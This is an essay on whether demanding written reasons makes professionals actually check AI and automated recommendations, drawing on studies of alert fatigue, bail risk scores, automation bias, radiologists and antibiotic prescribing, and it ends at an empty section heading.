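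Repetition may be partly a result of ignored reminders as well as a cause, because a clinician who ignores a vaccination reminder will probably see it again at the patient's next visit. Ancker and colleagues found no evidence of desensitization to six newly introduced reminders, since clinicians didn't accept them less often as the months passed. But they also cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

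The evidence that people respond faster with practice is stronger. In *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022) followed 1,152 doctors in Singapore from the day their hospital introduced an alert about urinary catheters. Whenever a doctor opened the patient's record, the alert asked whether the patient still needed the catheter, which can cause infection. Each patient triggered more than 30 alerts on average. Doctors dismissed 91.2% of the 66,049 alerts. They dismissed 72.5% of all the alerts in under three seconds and 13.2% in under one second, too fast to have read the text.

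Doctors in Singapore took an average of 5.90 seconds to respond to the alert the first time they saw it and 2.43 seconds the 60th time. A claims handler with 40 claims a day would reach her 60th reason box halfway through her second day. Some of the drop in response time is harmless, because doctors don't need to reread the same guideline every time. The doctors who saw the alert 60 times may also have been faster from the start. But each alert concerned a different patient or day, and a doctor who closes it as soon as they recognize it hasn't considered whether that patient's catheter should come out that day.

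To measure habit, Wang and colleagues used a formula from research on learning:

H(next) = H(now) + α × (action − H(now))

H is the strength of the habit, which starts at 0. The action counts as 1 if the doctor dismisses the alert and 0 if she doesn't, and α is the speed at which habits form. With α at 0.05, the first dismissal raises H to 0.05, the 14th raises it to just over 0.5, and the 60th raises it to about 0.95. Responding properly to the next alert would lower H only to about 0.91, so a doctor can't easily undo a habit by paying attention once.

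For each standard deviation increase in this measure of habit, doctors' odds of dismissing the next alert rose by 64% to 81%. But the measure only summarizes earlier dismissals, so a doctor who keeps dismissing the alert because a colleague is responsible for the catheter would also score highly. The analysis compared each doctor with herself over time, which removes fixed differences between doctors but not the effect of a good reason that persists from one alert to the next.

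The Singapore doctors could have stopped the alerts by recording why the patient needed the catheter. Dismissing an alert was quicker at the time, but it meant the alert would return. A doctor who carefully weighed the effort might still have dismissed it, because a proper answer would mostly have saved time for the next doctor who opened the record. But the speed of the responses suggests that many doctors weren't weighing anything, which supports the view that people can take shortcuts without choosing to.

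Bad timing can make any prompt worse. The kidney-disease alert also appeared when the doctor opened the patient's record, which Samal and colleagues consider a major flaw. One doctor objected to getting the alert for a patient they had never met. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), hospital staff said they quickly dismissed alerts like this because they had opened the record to do something else. The claims handler's reason box would at least appear when she was ready to decide.

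### Which choice needs a reason?

Prescribing software generally requires a reason only from doctors who disagree with an alert, not from those who accept it and cancel the order. Agreeing therefore takes less effort than disagreeing. A tool that required reasons only for agreement would make disagreeing easier.

The size of the effect depends on how much the user cares about being right. Suppose the claims handler minds a wrong acceptance or a wrong refusal as much as five minutes of typing, and writing a reason takes her one minute. She thinks the AI's recommendation has a probability p of being right. If only refusals need a reason, her expected loss is 5 × (1 − p) minutes if she accepts and 5 × p + 1 minutes if she refuses. She will accept whenever p is above 0.4, including when p is between 0.4 and 0.5 and she thinks the recommendation is probably wrong.

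| Reason required for | She accepts if she thinks the chance that the AI is right is above |
|---|---|
| Refusing only | 40% |
| Accepting only | 60% |
| Both | 50% |

The less she cares about errors, the more the typing affects her decision. If a wrong decision bothered her no more than the minute of typing, a tool that demanded reasons only for refusals would lead her to accept everything. Like general suspicion, these rules only move the point at which she accepts. A rule that requires reasons for both choices, like the one in Tao and colleagues' experiment, avoids this push in principle, but accepting will still be less work than refusing if the AI supplies a justification she can paste.

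In the hospitals, the asymmetry clearly didn't stop doctors from disagreeing with the alerts. Choosing a reason from a menu takes about a second, whereas obeying the alert might mean finding another drug. Reasons would have to be harder to give to discourage overrides, and with millions of irrelevant warnings, that would waste a great deal of doctors' time.

The kidney-disease alert made agreement especially easy, because the software had already ticked the recommended drug order. Doctors who clicked "accept" often changed their minds before signing. When the alert proposed starting one of the two main types of drug, they signed 33% to 39% of the orders they had placed. Samal and colleagues also found four cases in which a doctor seems to have signed an order by mistake. In one, the patient noticed a drug on her list that she had never taken, and the doctor agreed it was probably a misunderstanding.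 Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but we would expect such errors when agreeing takes less thought than disagreeing.

Doctors also postponed the alert until the next visit 182 times, which they could do without giving a reason. Samal and colleagues suggest that some of them lacked time, while others may have been avoiding the demand for a reason. Despite the overrides and postponements, the alert seems to have worked. In the trial, doctors who saw it gave treatment in line with its advice in 49.9% of cases, compared with 34.6% for doctors who didn't see it, and their patients' blood pressure fell more. Doctors who saw the alert often ordered the treatment outside it. The trial tested the alert as a whole, so we can't tell whether the demand for a reason contributed.

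The same asymmetry is appearing in designs for AI tools. *MultiRetNet* (2026) proposes a system that grades eye disease in people with diabetes. If the clinician agrees with the AI's grade, the case moves on with no further action, but if she rejects it, the tool records a reason code such as "low image quality". Developers have good reason to want these codes, which help them find where the AI fails. But a tired clinician who doubts a grade can save herself a step by agreeing, and then the developers won't learn about any failure.

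### Judges who overrule a recommendation

Courts have used this asymmetry too. In 2011 Kentucky made risk scores mandatory in bail decisions. For defendants with low or moderate scores, the default became release without money bail. Judges had to give a reason to overrule this default, according to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article in the Kentucky Law Journal.

Having to give a reason did little to deter judges from overruling the default. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the release rate for these defendants rose by only four percentage points, from 63% to 67%, when it would have risen by 37 if judges had always followed the default. Within a couple of years, the rate was lower than before the reform. The median judge overruled the default about two thirds of the time. Some judges followed it in more than 70% of cases and others almost never did.

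Stevenson and Doleac suggest that elections explain part of this. Voters may punish a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime, but hardly notice if she detains someone harmless. Writing a reason is a trivial burden compared with the risk of losing her job. Stevenson and Doleac counted decisions and didn't analyse what judges wrote, so their figures can't show whether the reasons were thoughtful. They do show that professionals may keep disagreeing as often as they like even when they have to explain why.

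Recommendations had more influence in borderline cases. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared cases in which Kentucky judges received a recommendation with cases in which they didn't. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%. Kentucky already used algorithmic predictions before it introduced the recommendations, so the recommendations weren't giving judges new information about defendants. Albright argues that a recommendation protects judges from blame, because if a released defendant is arrested again, the judge is blamed less if she followed the recommendation and more if she went against it.

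On this account, the person who disagrees with a recommendation takes on the blame, which discourages disagreement even when nobody has to write anything. Requiring a reason discourages it further and creates a record that others could use against that person. These effects are hard to separate in Kentucky if the requirement to give a reason arrived together with the recommendations. A welfare caseworker who has to explain why she overruled a profiling system would face both pressures, and might follow a score she doubts because nobody would ask her to defend doing so.

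Whether software should discourage overrides depends on who is usually right when the person and the system disagree. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. A rule that discouraged those judges from overriding would have improved their decisions even if they never wrote a meaningful reason. In the Riyadh hospitals, where the pharmacists considered most overrides appropriate, the same rule would have done harm.

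WUKY's *Kentucky lawmaker seeking more info on how judges weigh sentencing decisions* (2026) reports that state representative Jason Nemes has proposed making judges explain departures from the typical sentence. The proposal concerns sentencing guidelines rather than a risk score, and Nemes argues that judges owe the public an explanation. A written reason could provide one even if the judge wrote it after deciding on the sentence. But a judge who gave the typical sentence without considering the case wouldn't have to explain it.

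### Reasons entered in AI tools

Few published records exist so far of the reasons people enter in machine-learning tools. The closest example comes from Stanford Hospital, which tested an AI-driven warning system on four medical units between January 2021 and November 2022. A model scored each patient's risk of deteriorating. When the score passed 65, an alert prompted doctors and nurses to meet, assess the patient, and record why the patient might be deteriorating and what they would do. They could tick boxes or write under "other".

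Jeong, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging ChatGPT for thematic analysis of medical best practice advisory data*, analysed the 778 written entries to test whether a chatbot could sort them by topic. They excluded 153 (20%) as uninformative, whereas 68% of the free text in Riyadh was nonsense. The entries they kept averaged 106 characters. One gave low blood pressure and a need for oxygen as the reasons for a patient's decline, and another recorded that the team had started comfort care after talking to the family.

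Professionals can write useful things in a box attached to an AI system, at least when the question is about the patient. But the Stanford staff had an easier question than the claims handler. They described what they had found and what they would do next, and didn't have to say why they agreed or disagreed with the score. They had also just discussed the patient with colleagues, so they had something to write down. And because they could tick a box instead, those who chose to write probably had more to say than those who didn't.

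*Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence through secure FHIR pipelines* (2026), a design for connecting AI models to hospital records, recommends making explanations voluntary for a similar reason. The tool would give clinicians a quick, optional way to record why they disagreed. This should produce fewer entries like "CCCC" and make the remaining explanations more useful to whoever maintains the model. However, an optional box doesn't require clinicians to think about the advice, because anyone who hasn't done so can leave it empty.

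## Do stakes and accountability produce real engagement?

A claims handler who types "looks fine" for every file may be using her time sensibly. If checking a recommendation takes effort and rarely changes anything she cares about, she has little reason to do it, whatever the software makes her type afterwards. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) built a theory of overreliance on this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They propose that a user chooses between engaging with the task, by working out her own answer or checking the AI's, and just relying on the AI, based on the effort and expected benefit of each. They call this choice strategic but also write that the weighing is subconscious, so she may not notice it.

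If they are right, people should check more when they have more to lose, and professionals whose decisions matter to them should satisfice less than survey respondents do.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the theory in five studies with 731 people in total, recruited from Prolific. Participants had to identify which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested an answer that was right about 80% of the time. People working alone in pilot tests were right 83.5% of the time, so neither the person nor the AI was clearly more accurate. In some versions, the AI also marked its route on the maze. When its answer was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line would find the mistake.

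Marking the route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no detectable difference in smaller ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did no better than giving the answer alone, presumably because people had to trace them on the maze themselves. In another version, the AI's line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

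In the fourth study, 114 participants worked on the largest mazes, earning one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. Half saw the AI's route and the rest saw only its answer. People accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn 50 cents. The estimated effect was 0.93, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) of 0.41 to 1.46.

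The paper doesn't state the scale of these numbers. If they are log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes, the higher bonus cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer by about 60%. Someone who accepted half of the wrong answers with a one-cent bonus would accept about 28% of them with a 50-cent bonus, with an interval of 19% to 40%.

People responded even though checking earned them little. The session seems to have had 16 mazes, with a wrong suggestion on four. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have earned about three quarters of the available bonus, so perfect checking could add only about 12 cents per maze at the higher rate and a quarter of a cent at the lower one.

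Making the AI's answer easier to check by marking the route had an even larger effect, 2.47 compared with 0.93 for the bonus on the same scale. An employer may therefore reduce errors more with a tool that shows where to look than with a reward for being right, although the comparison depends on the size of the bonus and on how clearly a line through a wall reveals a mistake.

In the fifth study, 76 people chose repeatedly between solving mazes with the AI's answer alone for 100 credits and solving them with an explanation as well for fewer credits. They were willing to give up about 19 more credits for an explanation that marked the route than for one that gave written directions. The difference was worth about two cents, but it suggests that people will give up money to avoid mental effort, as the theory requires.

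Earlier tests of the theory were less encouraging than these results. Before the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues preregistered two studies of similar predictions about task difficulty and explanations, using questions about Wikipedia articles. The effects didn't look large, so they stopped early and didn't report the numbers. They suspect that even the longer texts were easy to skim, which is plausible, but they still found support for the theory on a task they chose after another had shown little.

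They also caution that some participants enjoyed the mazes, that nobody used the AI for long, and that the results may not apply where a wrong decision does serious harm. Because the bonus rewarded only correct answers, the payment study doesn't show that higher stakes make people write better reasons.

### When is checking worth the effort?

An invented example shows what the theory implies for a claims handler. The value to her of checking a recommendation is roughly:

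value of checking = chance the AI is wrong × chance a check finds the error × cost to her of missing it

Suppose a reviewer's AI tool is wrong on 10% of files, a careful check finds 60% of its errors, and she loses 50 units of whatever she cares about for each error she misses. Checking is then worth 0.10 × 0.60 × 50 = 3 units per file. If the effort of checking is equivalent to 2 units, she should check.

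| | Chance of an error | Cost of missing it | Value of checking | Value minus 2 units of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handler with a fairly good AI | 10% | 50 | 3 | +1 |
| Handler with a very good AI | 2% | 50 | 0.6 | −1.4 |
| Survey respondent whose answer has no consequences | Any | About 0 | About 0 | About −2 |

The survey respondent has no reason to make an effort unless she enjoys it or wants to help, as we would expect from Krosnick's motivation condition. The handler has more reason to make an effort, but only while the AI makes enough mistakes. With these numbers, checking isn't worthwhile when the error rate is below about 6.7%.

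A better AI could therefore lead to worse decisions. At an error rate of 10%, the handler checks every file and misses 4 of the 10 errors in every hundred files. If the developers reduce the rate to 6%, she stops checking and misses all 6. The error rate has to fall below 4% before her employer is better off than with the original AI.

The example also assumes that checking never leads her to reject good advice. If she wrongly rejected 2% of the good recommendations, and also lost 50 units each time, checking would be worth only 2.1 units with the fairly good AI. With the very good AI, checking would do more harm than good even if it took no effort.

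A reason box that accepts any text doesn't change this calculation, because the handler makes the same small effort to type something whether or not she checks. To change her choice, the prompt has to make thinking easier or give an empty entry worse consequences. With the very good AI, the prompt could open the policy at the relevant clause, so that checking took only half a unit of effort and became just worthwhile.

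The handler's employer could have a supervisor read one entry in ten and send back the empty ones. If each returned entry caused her 20 units of trouble, an empty entry would cause 2 units on average, more than the 1.4 units she loses by checking. She would then do better to check, as long as writing a real reason took less than 0.6 units of effort and she couldn't produce a convincing one without checking, for example by pasting in the AI's justification.

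This fits the results for the crowd workers who had to quote the page and the students who expected a class discussion. But the calculation leaves out people who act from habit. They may not respond to higher stakes until something interrupts them.

### Who pays for a missed error?

The 50 units in the example are the cost to the handler, but people usually call a decision "high-stakes" because it matters a great deal to a patient, an applicant or an employer. If wrongly refusing a claim costs the claimant 50 units but the handler feels only a tenth of that, checking is worth 0.3 units to her, even if the AI is wrong 10% of the time. She would have to feel two thirds of the claimant's loss for checking to be worth 2 units of effort.

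Most professionals care about the people their decisions affect, so the true share is rarely zero. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that high stakes may discourage people from relying on an AI, because doing the task well is worth more. But they also mention clinicians who had no time to read explanations of individual predictions and wanted evidence that somebody had tested the tool properly. Those clinicians might have cared deeply about every patient and still found the effort too great.

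Using an AI may also weaken a person's sense of responsibility. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* argues that an interface can become a "moral buffer" between its user and the people she may harm, especially if she sees the computer as a legitimate authority. The paper mainly concerns military systems and makes an ethical argument rather than reporting a measurement. But it suggests why the handler might feel the claimant's loss less when the software recommends a refusal than when the refusal is her own idea.

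The user's own stakes may also favour one answer over the other. Suppose auditors often find payments that the insurer shouldn't have made, but claimants rarely challenge a refusal. The handler could protect herself by being more suspicious of all claims and refusing more of them, without reading or judging any of them more carefully.

### When do people think harder because they have to explain?

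Accountability can give people a personal stake in decisions that mostly affect others. For example, a handler who may have to explain a refusal to her supervisor has something to lose if she can't. But she may prepare by coming up with a justification instead of thinking carefully about the decision.

In a review of accountability research, Hall (2015) notes that accountability can reduce people's biases or make them worse, and that some researchers think too much of it can be as harmful as too little. A National Academies chapter on intelligence analysis calls accountability "no panacea" and recommends that agencies test new forms of it in the field before relying on them.

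Both draw on a 1999 review by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, who concluded that people are most likely to think hard and question themselves if they learn, before forming a judgement, that they will have to explain it. It also helps if people don't know what the audience thinks, and if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and how people reached the judgement.

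If the handler knows that her supervisor likes quick payments, she can write whatever will please him. If she doesn't know what he thinks, she has to consider what he might object to, and she may notice a weakness in her reasoning. But if she has already approved the claim, she will probably look for arguments in its favour. *Accountability*, Psych Safety's summary of Tetlock's earlier work, describes how justifying past actions to superiors can be threatening when people think their jobs depend on it.

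*Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting about advertising copy among real account managers, researchers and creative staff. The participants had good information, but accountability sometimes led them to emphasize what was acceptable to the people they answered to rather than what was most accurate. According to the paper, this differs considerably from laboratory results.

Employers can hold people accountable for the results of their decisions or for how they make them. Judging by results works badly when the AI is usually right. If it is right 95% of the time, a claims handler who accepts every AI recommendation without reading the file makes 5 errors in 100 files, while a colleague whose checks find 60% of the AI's errors makes 2. A manager would need many files, and the right answer to each, to tell the two handlers apart. Results can also mislead in individual cases, since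 a careful handler may pay a fraudulent claim that nobody could have spotted.

*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) describes another problem with judging by results. When a system is much better than its user, managers may blame the user for a bad outcome even though she was right to trust the system. Users of such systems may also interfere too much and make the results worse.

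A reason box suits accountability for how people decide, because the handler uses it to record what she considered. Someone still has to read the entries and be able to tell whether they are true, or she will learn to describe checks she never made. Timing also matters. Unlike a doctor who sees an alert after choosing a drug, the handler knows from earlier files that the box is coming, so she could think about her explanation while she reads the claim.

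### Pilots and automated aids

Psychologists have studied accountability in flight simulators, where people often trust automated advice over more reliable instruments. This tendency, called automation bias, can cause errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the automated aid doesn't flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong instruction from the aid. Errors of commission are much the same as overreliance.

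*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes how common these errors were when nobody held people accountable. Eighty students took part for course credit. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments never were. The aid gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

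Students thought the aid gave correct instructions only 82% of the time, when it actually did so 94% of the time, so blind faith in it doesn't explain this well. They could have found each of its errors by looking at an instrument they knew to be accurate. But looking away from the moving target took some effort, and the errors had no real consequences for them. Following the aid also worked fairly well. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

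In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds. This suggests that low effort had been part of the problem, as the cost-benefit theory would predict.

In *Automation Bias*, by contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues asked professional pilots of highly automated aircraft to fly simulated routes. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect, but those who said they felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, which describes parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots, reports the same association in both groups.

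The pilots' feelings of accountability weren't randomly assigned, so the result doesn't show that accountability works only if people feel it. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, and the researchers found the link after the main test had failed. Pilots are also used to being responsible for everyone on board, so an experimenter's request to explain themselves may not have added much. If so, a reason box could also add little for professionals who already take their decisions seriously, while those who don't might need more than a box to change their minds.

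Later experiments are too small to settle this. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* gave 52 undergraduates a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, except when they were accountable. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins asked 40 people to manage resources alongside an AI agent, and those who expected to justify their strategy shared more with it. This is evidence that accountability changes how people treat an AI, but it doesn't show that they judge its advice better.

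### A written justification that changed prescribing

The best evidence that requiring a reason can change professionals' behavior comes from a trial of antibiotic prescribing. Doctors prescribe most antibiotics in the United States for acute respiratory infections, and about half of these prescriptions are for conditions that antibiotics don't help, according to Medical Xpress' *Effectiveness of behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2016). The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, notes that more education may not help if doctors already know the guidelines. The researchers therefore tried to change how doctors applied them.

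*Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) tested three methods over 18 months. In one, when a doctor ordered an antibiotic for a condition that didn't call for one, the software asked her for a written justification in her own words and added it to the patient's record. If she wrote nothing, the record would say "no justification given" unless she cancelled the order.

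Another method, "suggested alternatives", warned doctors against the antibiotic and offered other treatments. The third, "peer comparison", emailed them comparisons of their prescribing with that of the best performers. The trial involved 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, according to EBSCO's *Behavioral Interventions Help Reduce Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescriptions for Acute Respiratory Infections*. The researchers randomly assigned each practice to receive none, one, two or all three of the methods.

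MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* gives the rates of inappropriate prescribing for the control group and the two methods that had a significant effect:

| | Start of trial | End of trial | Fall (points) | Fall beyond the control group's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | 11.0 | – |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 18.1 | About 7 |
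| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 16.3 | About 5 |

Both methods involved other people's opinions of the doctor. Suggested alternatives offered only information and had no significant effect. This fits the idea that doctors needed a reason to act on what they knew. But, as with need for cognition in the meal experiment, finding one effect significant and another non-significant doesn't show that the two effects differ.

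Prescribing in the control group fell by more than the extra reduction from written justification. Jeffrey Gerber, a specialist in children's infectious diseases, pointed out in The Hospitalist's *Even modest reductions are important* that the control group's doctors knew researchers were monitoring them. If they prescribed less for this reason, they were responding to a mild form of accountability, and the trial underestimated the effect written justification would have in unmonitored practices. But prescribing may also have been falling anyway.

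An earlier, small pilot did not show the same effect. In *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016), inappropriate prescribing fell by 8.0 points among three clinicians whose only intervention was having to write justifications and by 8.6 points among four who received no intervention. Groups this small could reveal only an enormous effect, so the pilot is weak evidence against the main trial. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a broader review of trials in children, found more consistent reductions from accountability and performance feedback than from digital tools alone.

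The effect faded once the justification box was gone. Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, looked at the same practices a year after the interventions stopped. USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work* reports the rates, which start slightly higher than the original trial's final figures:

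| | When the interventions stopped | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | About 14% | About 12% |
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The gap between the justification group and the control group shrank from about 8 points to 2. Doctors who had received peer comparison kept more of their improvement, and CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that the researchers suggested careful prescribing had become part of how these doctors saw themselves professionally. The justification seems to have worked mainly while doctors had to write it. We would expect this if the requirement made prescribing more burdensome rather than changing doctors' beliefs about antibiotics, and it suggests that an employer would have to keep requiring the justification.

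### Why it may have worked when override boxes fail

A doctor who types "CCCC" into a box for dismissing drug alerts can expect nobody to notice. In the antibiotic trial, however, an empty or silly reason would stay in the patient's record, where the next doctor might read it. That doctor would probably know the guidelines too, so "patient has a cold" would be a weak justification for antibiotics. The trial therefore made perfunctory answers riskier without anyone having to grade them.

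The easiest way for a doctor to avoid the antibiotic box was to cancel the unnecessary prescription, which was usually also the right thing to do. With a drug alert, a doctor who wants to avoid giving a reason has to abandon an order that is often sound, so she has more incentive to type nonsense and carry on. The antibiotic prompt also appeared only for a narrow group of prescriptions that were likely to be wrong, whereas the hospitals in Riyadh produced millions of mostly irrelevant alerts.

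These advantages make it hard to know how much thinking the justification caused. Some doctors may have tried to defend an antibiotic, realized that they couldn't, and changed their minds. Others may have cancelled it to avoid the typing or the embarrassment. The trial counted only prescriptions for conditions that didn't need antibiotics, so both would look like the same improvement. The researchers tracked return visits for possible bacterial infections as a safety check, but this only indirectly measures whether doctors got better at telling who needed treatment. A doctor could also have avoided the justification box by recording a diagnosis that justified the drug. The clinics had also volunteered, so their doctors may have been unusually willing to change.

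An insurer could copy the design for a type of claim that its AI often gets wrong. If the AI keeps recommending payment for flood damage under policies that exclude floods, the insurer could require handlers to explain each such payment in a note that stays in the claimant's file. Even a handler who refused payment just to avoid writing the note would usually be right. But if the insurer required a note for every recommendation a handler accepted, most of the payments this discouraged would be ones the insurer should make.

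## Does expertise prevent superficial answers?

An experienced claims handler knows which policies exclude floods and what a staged burglary looks like. According to satisficing theory, people with more ability satisfice less, so she should write better reasons than a trainee and much better ones than a member of the public answering a survey.

Survey researchers usually measure ability by education rather than expertise. Education suits questionnaires that cover schools, taxes and foreign policy because it helps a little with almost any question, whereas expertise helps a lot with one kind of task. A claims handler who left school at sixteen may spot a bad claim faster than a colleague with a doctorate in history. Krosnick's definition of ability includes practice in thinking about a topic, but the survey findings mostly concern general ability, so they are weak evidence about experts.

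Expertise could reduce superficial answers by making advice easier to check. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammogram reading, suggests that radiologists who have recently read many mammograms may find abnormalities faster and more accurately without extra mental effort. Suppose an insurer's AI is wrong on 5% of files, and the handler loses 50 units of whatever she cares about for each error she misses. A trainee who catches 30% of the errors gains 0.05 × 0.30 × 50 = 0.75 units per file by checking, which isn't worthwhile if checking takes 4 units of effort. An expert who catches 80% gains 2 units, so checking is worthwhile if it takes her 1 unit of effort.

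But experts also rely on practised shortcuts. *Exploring tutor perceptions and current practices in facilitating diagnostic reasoning* describes how clinicians may recognise a case as matching ones they have seen before, and work through it more deliberately only if they don't. This usually serves them well. However, a claims handler who has paid a thousand claims for burst pipes may mistake a flood claim for another one. If the AI also recommends payment, she has even less reason to look again.

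### Wrong advice at different levels of experience

In the best-known test of whether experience protects people from bad AI advice, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale used in breast imaging. The radiologists believed they were seeing suggestions from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

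| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| AI wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists did much better than the less experienced ones when the AI was wrong and no worse when it was right, so their advantage didn't come from rejecting good suggestions. But they still rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the AI was wrong, despite averaging over 15 years of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The two rows also compare different mammograms. If those with wrong suggestions were harder to read, that difficulty caused some of the drop in accuracy.

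Experience gave more protection in a small study of a commercial AI system. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in 20 brain scans, with and without the AI. The AI produced at least one false alarm on half of the scans. Inexperienced radiologists were certain that there was no aneurysm at the site of a false alarm in 63% of readings without the AI, but in only 23% with it. For very experienced radiologists, the figure was 63% both with and without the AI.

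The very experienced radiologists were also faster with the AI, averaging 118 seconds per scan compared with 164 seconds for the inexperienced ones, as we would expect if experts can check advice with less effort. However, each group contained only three people. The AI also marked the suspicious spot, so an expert only had to recognise that it was harmless.

A larger study in Sweden is less encouraging. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 primary care physicians and medical students. Participants chose among three diagnoses for each photograph, first alone and then with advice from a made-up AI, which was wrong for three of the photographs. These are the results for those three:

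| Clinical experience | Correct alone | Correct with wrong AI advice | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 |

When given bad advice, the most experienced physicians were more accurate than everyone else, but mainly because they had been more accurate without it. Bad advice lowered their accuracy by about as many percentage points as it lowered the students', though they lost only about a third of their correct answers, compared with half for the students. Three photographs are too few to establish how experience affects resistance to bad advice in general.

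Participants in the study as a whole were also poor at telling good advice from bad. They were about as likely to abandon an answer they had got right alone when the AI was wrong (54%, 174 of 322) as to correct one they had got wrong alone when the AI was right (51%, 784 of 1,530). Their overall accuracy still rose from 64% to 75%, because the AI was usually right.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, reported a sharper contrast between experts and non-experts. They asked 623 members of the public to tell a type of skin cancer from a harmless mole, and 153 primary care physicians to name skin diseases from photographs. When the AI was wrong and a language model explained its answer, the public's accuracy fell by 21 percentage points, while wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary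 based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes the lead author as explaining that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training.

This explanation is difficult to accept because the physicians' task was so hard. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so bad advice couldn't lower their accuracy much. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is fairer. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong, and found a smaller share of them among the physicians than among the students.

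But this measure can also label physicians deferential when they simply didn't know the answer. Each physician saw about two or three wrong suggestions. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 70% to 80% chance of getting all of those cases wrong and being labelled deferential.

Experts can also err by ignoring good advice. Experienced radiologists are more likely than novices to dismiss correct AI advice, especially when it contradicts their first diagnosis, according to research cited in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. A 2025 study of 223 dermatologists found that they relied little on AI overall, but relied on it more when it was right. By contrast, participants in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, accepted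 half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted them less than the correct ones on average. These last two studies used different tasks, so the difference in their results may not be due to expertise.

### Physicians using language models

Medical training doesn't make people immune to a chatbot's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

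About 70% of the physicians consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician. Those who received the flawed recommendations scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. That is an average across six cases, three of which had sound advice. If the errors did not affect scores in those three, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the other three.

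Everyone had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. The difference in scores also doesn't show why physicians missed the errors. They may not have checked, or they may have checked but not known enough to recognize them. They could use conventional sources, so a physician who didn't know a fact could have looked it up.

### Teaching doctors to check themselves

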